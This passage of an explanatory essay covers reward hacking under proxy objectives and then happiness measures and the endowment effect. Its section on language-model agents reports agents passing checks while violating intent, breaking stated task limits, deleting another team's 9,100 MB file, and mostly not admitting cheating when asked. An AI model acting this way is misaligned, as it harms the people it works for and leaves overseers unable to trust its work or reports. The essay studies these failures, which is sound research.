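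Abrupt changes are harder to guard against than gradual ones because they are hard to predict from the trend among smaller agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from those of a policy that people had already checked. They scored each detector by the chance that it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 88.9 per cent on a traffic proxy but 45.2 per cent on the pandemic proxy. Every detector they tried scored below 60 per cent on at least one proxy.

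### Why a good correlation breaks

Pan and colleagues found that most of these proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, including in some cases where the agents did harm. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from proxies of this kind, which correlate with the true reward under some ordinary behaviour, called the *base policy*. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent optimises such a proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy.

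This excludes a reward that is the opposite of the true one, since nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. It also excludes mediocre results that still beat the base policy. Reward hacking in this sense is narrower than overoptimisation. The recommender described earlier was overoptimising as soon as its utility began to fall from its peak of 20, but if we take its starting utility of 16 as the baseline, it was reward hacking only once its utility fell below 16.

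The correlation breaks because the optimiser goes looking for situations that the base policy hardly ever produces. Human drivers almost never stop for good on an on-ramp, so such stops have almost no effect on the correlation between average speed and commute time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a convenient formula for a similar problem with AI systems that write answers:

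r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose the reward for an answer is r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that the answer is acceptable, s is an irrelevant feature that the reward also favours, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, and q and s vary independently and equally between 0 and 1 in ordinary answers, the correlation between r and q is above 0.99. But if the system finds an unusual kind of answer with s at 20 and q at 0, that answer earns a reward of 2, twice the most that any ordinary answer could earn, so training favours it.

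Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and in two other settings. In one, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, but it can also stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The other is a language model with a reward model that predicts human ratings. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

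| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tried |

In every row, the agent that optimised the proxy did worse than the base policy. Where there was also an agent trained on the true reward, it did better than the base policy, so improvement was possible.

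In a further experiment that supports their explanation, Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy again, but penalized them for departing from the base policy. In the diabetes simulator, penalizing unusual *actions* did not help, and the best agent scored −73.4, slightly below the base policy. An agent can give a little less insulin than usual each time, and the differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual *patient states* raised the score to −54.7. So the harm seems to come mainly from the patient states the agent brings about, rather than from any single dose.

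### Treating a means as an end

A reward that omits nothing can also mislead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell which. If it wrongly assumes she enjoys them, it will keep cooking vegetables when she would have loved a healthier ice cream.

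An example with only three states shows how much damage this confusion can do. In the *common state*, the agent receives a reward of 0 per step. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to the *instrumental goal*, where it receives −1. From there, it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 1/100. A full trip then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns a reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

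Suppose the reward also gives a little credit for progress. The *value* of a state is roughly the reward the agent can expect from there onwards, compared with its long-run average. The instrumental goal has a very high value because the terminal goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant, it equals (1 − β) × reward + β × value, with β above zero. The table shows a proxy with β = 0.03 and values measured relative to the common state.

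| State | True reward | Value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The proxy reward for the terminal goal is almost exactly right, but a full trip earns about 1.0 per step under the proxy, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.9. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stops one step short of the terminal goal and stays there, with a true reward of −1 per step. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the same thing happens once M is large enough and ε small enough.

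Their theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit the unrewarding states that lead to them. A similar problem arose in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward that gave credit for getting close to the key, and the agent went to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there.

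Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute and build up from there. If the AI is rewarded for each short success, it could repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and generates no more reward. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI might then get stuck at another intermediate stage.

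### Language-model agents that pass the check

Language-model agents now write software and operate computers, and an automatic check often determines whether they have finished a task. The check is a proxy for what the user wanted. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking by these agents as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Counting cases is difficult because human inspectors and AI judges are both unreliable. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

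At the start of December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) also reports Gray Swan's figures of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and, for the two worst models, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

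One of the incidents resembles the sale of the ring. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This increased free space, as instructed, but the other team's need for the file was an attribute the instruction didn't mention.

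Other incidents are less like omission, because the designers stated the limits and the agent broke them anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the institute's results on cybersecurity tasks. All five models it tested cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The institute treats its estimates of how often they cheated as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

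Pan and colleagues expected that, without countermeasures, reward hacking would get worse as agents became more capable. Gray Swan's results show no such simple trend, since some of the most capable models cheat least. This doesn't contradict the simulations, which compared agents of different sizes with the same faulty reward, whereas AI companies train their models differently and some may have worked harder to prevent cheating.

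An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often when it works with others, an effect absent from the simulations of single agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

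### How far the simulations apply to human welfare

The main difficulty is that the "true" rewards in these experiments are themselves proxies for what people want. In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true reward and used a proxy that gave priority to the price of insulin. Neither choice is a mistake, but a real patient cares about both, and probably also about getting through dinner without thinking about insulin. The experiments measure how badly one formula substitutes for another, so even a formula that scored perfectly could omit something that matters to the patient.

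The same problem is more severe in the language-model experiment. Its true reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an agent on it because they had found that an agent could exploit that model too, given enough optimisation.

The mechanism probably carries over to welfare. It requires only an optimiser that can reach situations where the proxy and the true objective diverge, and there are surely many of those when the true objective is everything people care about. The effect sizes don't carry over. A traffic score of −57.38 against −2.28 doesn't mean anyone is 25 times worse off. Five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice either, because Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to study failure. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise tuned their training settings to ensure reward hacking would occur when there was no penalty.

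Simulated people also can't complain, so the drivers behind the stopped car on the ramp wait for as long as the simulation runs. Real drivers would honk and call the police, and somebody would probably switch the system off within the hour. But a patient whose insulin dose was always slightly too low might take much longer to notice.

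## Happiness scores and the experience machine

Unlike simulated drivers, people can say whether they accept the effects of optimizing a proxy. If the proxy is happiness, researchers can describe two options to someone and ask which would make them happier and which they would choose. A person who cared only about their own happiness would give the same answer to both questions.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tried this on 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. No one saw all 13 scenarios, and the telephone respondents heard only one. The researchers modelled their happiness questions on those in large social surveys that economists already use to measure welfare. Most people answered both questions,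 and a smaller group answered only one, as a check.

### More sleep or more money

All three samples considered two jobs that differ mainly in pay, hours and sleep. One pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on an average work night. The other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only about 6 hours of sleep. The table shows the answers, as percentages, of people who were asked both questions. The student figures leave out the 8 per cent who expected no difference in happiness.

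| Sample | Expected to be happier with more sleep | Would choose more sleep | Happier with sleep, but would choose money | Happier with money, but would choose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 70 | 59 | 12 | 1 |
| National telephone survey | 81 | 75 | 7 | 1 |
| Cornell students | 52 | 30 | 23 | 1 |

A small majority of the students expected to be happier in the job that allowed more sleep, but only 30 per cent would have taken it. If a careers office gave every student the job they expected to be happier in, about a quarter would get one they would have turned down.

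Across all the scenarios, predicted happiness and choice agreed 83 per cent of the time. They agreed most often when little was at stake. Offered a free slice of apple or orange, only 5 per cent of students with a view about their happiness chose against it. But 35 per cent expected to be happier in an interesting summer internship and would still take a boring one that helped them get a job, and only 3 per cent did the opposite. (Some questionnaires asked about happiness in the first few minutes after choosing, which may favour the interesting internship. Over the ten student scenarios, though, this wording and a question about life as a whole both produced disagreements 22 per cent of the time.)

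Asking one person both questions may itself encourage different answers. The average gap between the two sets of answers was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when separate groups answered them, so perhaps a third of the larger gap comes from asking the same people both.

In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. If these choices reflect what people care about, predicted happiness seems to give money too little weight, whereas household wealth, the proxy in the example where the grandmother's ring was sold, gave it too much. Some psychologists would say the choices are mistaken, because people deciding on paper give too much weight to things with numbers attached, such as salaries, and too little to how they will feel.

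Some of the disagreements between people's choices and their predicted happiness look like ordinary weakness. In one scenario, a driver on the way to a concert sees a truck hit a parked car and leave. Twelve per cent of the Denver patients expected to be happier if they stopped to report it, but would drive on anyway. The happiness question doesn't seem to have missed any worthy value there. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any disagreements between their answers, only 7 per cent called them mistakes, and 23 per cent thought they would regret them. The researchers also asked what people would want themselves to choose, and the main results were the same when they used those answers in place of the choices.

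### What the happiness question left out

The students also predicted how the options would compare in 11 other aspects, including health, social life and sense of purpose. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated how much each prediction shifted the choice, holding predicted happiness and the other predictions constant. The table gives the shift, on a six-point scale of choice, for each extra point on an aspect's seven-point scale.

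| Aspect | All ten scenarios | Internship scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Own happiness | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Sense of purpose | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Control over one's life | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Family's happiness | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Social status | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Happiness matters most in both columns. Happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, compared with 21 per cent for the other 11 aspects together. Adding those 11 to happiness raised the figure only to 41 per cent, but in the internship scenario it raised the figure from 24 to 37 per cent. In that scenario, one extra point each for family happiness, purpose and status together shifted the choice by 0.54, twice the effect of one extra point of happiness.

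The share of people who choose against their predicted happiness also depends on how much money is at stake. Some patients imagined being a painter who could either achieve fame after death or earn more now, in three versions with different incomes. An average of 12 per cent chose against their predicted happiness at each income. Among those whose answers moved consistently with income, 22 per cent did so for at least one of the three. A survey that offers only one income will therefore miss some people who would give up happiness for something else.

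### Medical students and prestige

Hypothetical choices have no consequences for the people making them, so the same four economists also studied a real one. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin 2014) reports a survey of 561 students at 23 US medical schools who had just ranked the residency programmes where they hoped to train as doctors. Students think about this ranking for months, and the national matching system gives them almost no reason to lie about their preferences. Before learning where they would go, they rated their top four programmes on how happy they expected to be on a typical day and on features such as prestige, location and social life.

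Prestige affected the students' choices but not their predicted happiness. If two programmes differ only in prestige, by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the estimated coefficient of 2.5 for choice means that the odds of a student preferring the more prestigious one are e^(2.5 × 0.2), or about 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62 per cent. The coefficient for predicted happiness is zero, so the probability that the student expects to be happier at the more prestigious programme is 50 per cent. Predicted happiness also depended less than choices did on whether the programme suited the student's partner, and more on social life.

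To test whether prestige brings happiness later, the researchers asked the students how happy they expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, the rest of their careers and retirement. They combined these predictions using the weights that best predicted the students' choices. The coefficient for prestige was still 0.3, too small to distinguish from zero.

Students gave programme features very different weights when ranking programmes than when predicting their own happiness. Even so, when a student expected to be happier in one programme than another, they had ranked it higher 71 per cent of the time. This is partly because good programmes tend to be good in several ways at once, so almost any sensible weights favour them. Rankings and predicted happiness diverge when one feature has to be traded for another. If programme A has 20 points more prestige and programme B has 10 points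 more social life, the estimates imply that 58 per cent of students would choose A but only 42 per cent would expect to be happier there. An assistant that designed residencies to maximise predicted happiness would give up any amount of prestige for a slightly better social life.

### Weighting aspects by stated preference

If happiness scores leave out things people value, surveys can ask about those things too. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. More than 4,600 people then chose between pairs of imaginary options, such as somewhat better health or slightly more freedom. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each aspect. A well-being index could multiply the change in each aspect by its weight and add up the results, but this tracks welfare reliably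 only when the changes are small.

When people chose for themselves, they gave the most weight to the overall well-being of themselves and their family. Health came third and being a good, moral person fourth. Life satisfaction came eleventh, while two questions about feeling happy came 31st and 39th. Anxiety came 92nd, though it is the subject of one of the four well-being questions in the UK's national household survey.

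Social status ranked near the very bottom, with a weight that was negative or close to zero. This is odd because prestige mattered so much to the medical students. The researchers suspect that people answered according to the preferences they would like to have. Compared with a happiness score, a stated preference may better reflect what people endorse on reflection but be less useful for predicting what they will choose.

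*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, collected over a million stated choices from 3,358 people about 126 aspects of well-being. Its results again suggest that theories of well-being give too much attention to happiness and life satisfaction, and too little to family well-being, financial security and health. The study also found large differences between people within the same demographic group, so an index with one set of weights will misrepresent many of them. The list of possible aspects also has no obvious end. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, the research team's list has grown to more than 2,000.

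### Nozick's experience machine

The trades so far have involved modest amounts of happiness. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a trade that offers as much happiness as anyone could want. In his example, scientists have built a machine that can give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, feeling that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you wouldn't know that none of it was real. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

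Nozick expected people to refuse, and argued from this that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. If nothing else mattered, we would have no reason to turn down better feelings. He suggested that we want to do certain things rather than just feel as if we had done them, that we want to be a certain kind of person, and that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He also ruled out some easier reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, for example, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. (For a less fanciful case, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010), in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, mention people who sacrifice their lives for a cause.)

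If happiness scores are the proxy for welfare, the experience machine is the best possible choice, because everyone inside it would report the highest score. But someone might refuse to enter because they want a real friend rather than a simulated one, and the score doesn't measure that difference.

In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), the philosopher Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of the people he asked would not plug into the experience machine. But they may have had reasons other than valuing reality. A tank and electrodes are unpleasant to think about, and people may worry that the machine will break down even if the story says it won't.

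In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested how much people's reluctance to use the machine depends on the equipment. Only 29 per cent of participants would use the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave similar pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved how well they functioned in the real world. So part of the resistance is to the machine itself, but nearly half of the participants were still unwilling to accept the pleasant experiences from a pill.

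### Would people leave the machine?

People may also refuse to plug in because of *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer what they already have. Nozick's readers believe they live in the real world, so plugging in would mean giving up the only life they know. They may be defending that life because it is familiar rather than because it is real.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine a stranger coming to their door and telling them that their whole life so far has been a computer program, which somebody plugged them into by mistake. They can return to reality, or stay and forget the conversation. He gave different groups different information about their life outside the program.

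| Life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| No details | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |

About half stayed in the machine. If people cared mainly about living in reality, we would expect most of them to leave, at least when the life outside is comfortable. De Brigard concluded that Nozick's thought experiment gets much of its force from people's preference for the status quo. The Monaco result supports this, since no more people chose to leave even when they would be very rich outside.

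One reply is that the students' answers are also hard to reconcile with caring only about pleasure. With no details about the life outside, 54 per cent would have left a machine designed to give them pleasant experiences. Curiosity about what is real may explain some of those answers, but a happiness score omits that curiosity too. The prison result shows only that people wouldn't give up everything to live in reality, and Nozick's argument doesn't depend on their doing so.

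The reversed question isn't an exact reversal either, because leaving means losing every friend and relative you have known, or thought you knew. Someone who stays for their sake may be attached to those particular people rather than biased towards the familiar. A happiness score also omits this attachment, because the machine could supply new friends who were just as enjoyable.

Weijers tried to remove the influence of status quo bias and personal stakes by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, without noticing the switches. Respondents split roughly evenly between the machine and reality. The 84 per cent refusal rate for Nozick's offer therefore probably overstates how many people value reality for its own sake, but a large minority still seem to. A hedonist can reply that these people are mistaken about their own good.

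### In defence of happiness scores

Benjamin and colleagues name Jeremy Bentham and the economist Richard Layard among those who think happiness is the right goal for policy. On this view, the student who takes the boring internship may be making a mistake, and a happiness score is useful because it doesn't reproduce that mistake.

Happiness scores can appeal to people who aren't hedonists. In *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) treat choices as a good guide to preferences only under favourable conditions, such as full information, time to think and no temptation. A smoker's purchases don't meet these conditions. For many other things, such as clean air or low unemployment, individuals never get to make a choice that an economist could observe. Asking people how their lives are going provides at least some evidence in these cases.

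People are also poor at forecasting their own feelings. A 2003 study by Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that students randomly assigned to university halls of residence had overestimated how much the hall would affect their happiness. This weakens the surveys above, which compared choices with predicted rather than experienced happiness. Better forecasts might narrow the gap between choice and happiness, but Benjamin argues that they might also widen it. The medical students gave social life more weight when predicting their happiness than when choosing, and the research on student housing suggests that social life matters even more to the happiness people experience.

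The best defence may be to ask about life satisfaction instead of happiness. In an interview quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and that this leads in quite different directions from maximising happiness. The surveys partly support him. Among the Denver patients, life satisfaction disagreed with choice 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for either happiness question. Among the medical students, life satisfaction agreed with choice in 77 per cent of comparisons, and happiness in 71 per cent. But the coefficient for prestige was still only 0.7 for life satisfaction, compared with 2.5 for choice.

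### Life satisfaction in policy appraisal

Governments have begun to compare policies by their effect on life satisfaction, measured in *WELLBYs*, or wellbeing-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) allows officials to use WELLBYs in cost-benefit analysis and recommends valuing each at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a befriending scheme raised the life satisfaction of 1,000 lonely people by 0.2 points for a year, it would produce 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million. An appraisal based only on income might count the scheme as a pure cost.

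The calculation gives every point the same value, so raising someone from 3 to 4 counts the same as raising someone else from 7 to 8. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the public agrees. The researchers recruited 300 people to match the UK population by age, sex and party support, and described five lives to them, ranging from thriving to ill and lonely. The participants' median ratings of these lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

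Participants then imagined being policymakers. One policy would give everybody the same life, such as the one rated 6. Another would raise some people to 8 and lower the rest to 4, and the policymakers would not know which group they would be in. Someone who simply added up points would accept the unequal policy as long as fewer than half lost out. In choices like this one, the median participant rejected the policy if one person in five would lose, and accepted it only at one in ten. Overall, 87 per cent showed some aversion to inequality, and supporters of different parties gave similar answers. Some of this aversion may reflect people's tendency to exaggerate small risks, but a weaker form remained when Cooper and colleagues allowed for that. A total of WELLBYs therefore omits how they are distributed, which most people seem to care about.

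People also disagree about what the survey questions mean. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, found that respondents often interpret the questions differently from how researchers assume, although small changes in wording help. For instance, unemployed people tend to answer about their present misery, while people in work are more likely to consider the longer run. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the interpretation affects appraisals. If the score measures how life is going at the moment, the usual calculation gives the cost of unemployment as a single sum. If people are instead rating their lives as a whole, the same figure is a cost for every year, and the total is many times larger.

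## Personal possessions: owners' prices and AI agents that trade

Possessions are usually valued at their market price, which, unlike a happiness score, comes from people other than the one whose welfare is in question. Insurers pay the market price after a burglary, and an assistant that maximised household wealth would check it before selling a ring. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Endowment Effect*, a lesson in personal finance, the owner of some fondly remembered sneakers asks $130 for them and is offered $50. The lesson recommends setting emotional attachment aside to judge more accurately what one's things are "truly worth". That treats the attachment as the owner's mistake, but if the attachment is one of the things the owner cares about, the market price is wrong because it leaves the attachment out.

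There is a simple reason to expect market prices to be too low for the things people keep. Anyone who valued a ring at less than its market price could have sold it already. So if an owner knows the price and selling is easy, the price is closer to a lower limit on the ring's value to them than to an estimate of it. (This doesn't work for the contents of an attic, which people often keep because selling them is a nuisance.)

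Economists call the lowest payment for which an owner would give something up *willingness to accept*, and the most a person would pay to obtain it *willingness to pay*. Standard economic theory predicts that the two will be almost equal for a cheap object. Someone who wouldn't sell a mug for less than $5 seems to value it at $5, so they should pay nearly that much for one. People mostly don't behave this way. They tend to value a thing more once they own it, which is called the *endowment effect*.

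### The mug markets

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) set up small markets in university classrooms for *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In the first, 44 economics students at Cornell began by trading tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a value that varied from student to student. Half the students owned a token and half could buy one. Each student marked on a list of prices whether they would trade at each price, and the experimenters then worked out the price at which supply met demand.

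The tokens were handed out at random, so about half should have gone to people who valued them less than the typical buyer did, and those people should have sold them. That would make 11 trades in each market, and the students made 12, 11 and 10.

Next, every other student received a Cornell coffee mug, which cost $6 in the campus bookshop. The rules were nearly the same as before, and the students knew that the trades in one of the four mug markets would be carried out. Again there should have been about 11 trades in each market, but the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2. The table gives median prices for two of these markets and for three later experiments at Canadian universities.

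| Experiment | Owners' selling price | Buyers' price | Expected trades | Actual trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell, first mug market | $5.25 | $2.75 | 11 | 4 |
| Cornell, last mug market | $5.25 | $2.25 | 11 | 2 |
| Simon Fraser, price drawn at random | $5.75 | $2.25 | 14.5 | 6 |
| Simon Fraser, with "choosers" | $7.12 | $2.87 | 12.5 | 3 |
| British Columbia, with "choosers" | $7.00 | $2.00 | 19 | 1 |

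The token markets rule out confusion and the effort of trading as explanations. Students who traded tokens almost perfectly had presumably understood the form, and a mug takes no more effort to trade than a token. Kahneman and colleagues also tested whether the students were haggling. In one experiment, they drew the price at random and told everyone that their answers couldn't affect it, but owners still asked for more than twice what buyers offered.

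The "choosers" in the last two experiments had no mug. At each price on the list, they chose between receiving a mug and receiving the money. Owners deciding whether to sell also end up with either a mug or money. Yet at Simon Fraser the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87 and less than half of the owners' $7.12. So most of the gap between owners and buyers seems to come from reluctance to give up the mug, and very little from reluctance to spend money.

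*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports a simpler experiment without prices. One class of 76 students received mugs, filled in a questionnaire, and could then swap the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate by holding up a piece of coloured paper. Another class of 87 started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class of 55 chose between the two, and 56 per cent chose the mug. If ownership made no difference, about 44 per cent of the mug owners and 56 per cent of the chocolate owners would have swapped, or roughly 82 of the 163 students, but only about 17 did.

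This complicates any attempt to learn what people want from what they choose. An assistant that observed only the first class would conclude that students prefer mugs to chocolate by about eight to one, but if it observed only the second, it would conclude that they prefer chocolate by nine to one.

These students had owned their mugs for about an hour at most, and there were plenty of identical ones in the room. Kahneman and colleagues call this an *instant* endowment effect and distinguish it from the sentimental attachment that may grow over years of ownership. The experiments therefore don't measure the kind of attachment someone might have to a dead grandmother's ring. They suggest that owners can value a possession well above its market price even without such attachment.

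Suppose an assistant receives an offer of $4.50 for a student's mug. The student would ask for $5.25, but would have paid only $2.25 for a mug if they didn't already own one. Whether the assistant should accept depends on why those two prices differ.

### Loss aversion

Kahneman and colleagues favour *loss aversion* as the explanation. People judge a change against a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) puts the ratio at about two to one for modest sums of money.

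With that ratio, if gaining a mug is worth $2.50 to someone, losing one counts as $5, so an owner will ask $5. A chooser sees both the mug and the money as gains, so they will value the mug at $2.50. A buyer will offer about the same, if spending money in a normal purchase doesn't feel like a loss. This is roughly the pattern in the experiments. Kahneman and colleagues also describe an economist who bought some Bordeaux at about $10 a bottle, which would now sell for $200 a bottle at auction. He occasionally drinks one, but he won't sell any or buy more at $200.

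The extra value owners place on an object seems to come more from reluctance to give it up than from finding it more attractive. In another experiment, by George Loewenstein and Kahneman, some students received a pen and could later swap it for two chocolate bars. Of these students, 56 per cent kept the pen, while 24 per cent of the others chose a pen over the chocolate. But when both groups rated the attractiveness of various gifts, the owners rated the pen no higher than the others did.

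If loss aversion fully explains the gap between the student's buying and selling prices, the assistant should turn down the $4.50, because the sale would leave the student 75 cents worse off by their own valuation. It should use $5.25 when deciding whether to sell and $2.25 when deciding whether to buy. It also shouldn't assume that taking something away and later returning it leaves the owner as well off as before. For things people hold only to sell, such as a shopkeeper's stock, the assistant can use the market price, since Kahneman and colleagues expect no endowment effect for them.

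Kahneman and colleagues regard loss aversion as a basic feature of people's preferences rather than a mistake that experience would remove. A hedonist might still want to know how long the loss lasts, and whether the student misses the mug for a month or has forgotten it by dinner. These experiments didn't measure this, because they ended when the students left the room.

### Confusion, experience and the wish to wait

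Some economists think the gap has more to do with how experimenters ask for prices. In a common procedure, an owner writes down the lowest price they would accept for a mug, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the written price, the owner sells at the offer. Owners do best by writing down exactly what the mug is worth to them, because the written price affects only whether they sell, not how much they receive. An owner who values the mug at $3 but writes $5 will keep it when the offer is $4 and miss a $1 gain. But people who are used to haggling may write a high number out of habit.

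Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, noticed that researchers had guarded against subjects' misconceptions in different ways, including anonymity, practice rounds and training. When they used all the safeguards together, they found no significant gap between selling and buying prices.

If they are right, the student's $5.25 is partly an opening offer, and the student might value the mug at only $3. The assistant should then explain how it will use the answer, let the student practise on something unimportant, and ask again. If the new answer is below $4.50, it can sell the mug.

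Other economists have disputed how far this result extends. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the procedure and also found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent one for lottery tickets. They pointed out that Plott and Zeiler had collected lottery data with the same pattern but left them out of the published article. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied that their mug data still contradict the endowment effect, and that the lottery gaps occur alongside unstable attitudes to uncertainty. For instance, people's beliefs about how a lottery would turn out depended on whether they were naming a buying or selling price. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate the original result.

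Confusion about procedures probably explains part of the gap in some experiments. It is a less natural explanation of Knetsch's results, because his students didn't have to name a price and only had to hold up a piece of paper. (They may have taken the mug as a gift, though, and thought it rude to swap.)

Trading experience also seems to matter. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, studied nearly 500 people in a marketplace where collectors trade sports cards. Inexperienced consumers behaved as loss aversion predicts. People with intense trading experience behaved largely as standard theory predicts, even when the goods were mugs and chocolate bars. They differed from inexperienced consumers mainly in being more willing to part with what they owned.

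This doesn't justify an AI agent in selling the mug as a dealer would and ignoring the student's reluctance, even if the agent has, through reading, more trading experience than any human dealer. Dealers may have learned to regard everything as stock, or they may have become dealers because they never got attached to things in the first place. Neither explanation would show that other people's attachments are mistakes. An agent can reasonably correct an owner's ignorance of prices by telling them what similar mugs sell for, but List's data don't settle whether the owner should feel like a dealer about their own belongings.

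Kling, List and Zhao offer an explanation based on *commitment costs*. An owner who is unsure what a thing is worth, and expects to learn more later, gives up the chance to wait by selling now, and so asks a higher price to compensate. A buyer in the same position wants a discount. Kling and colleagues combine this with a behavioural anomaly that fades with market experience. If commitment costs are raising the student's price, an assistant can arrange for the student to be able to buy the mug back within a fortnight, a remedy that none of the other explanations suggests. The student might then accept $4.50 without having changed their mind about the mug.

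### When the mug has no exact price

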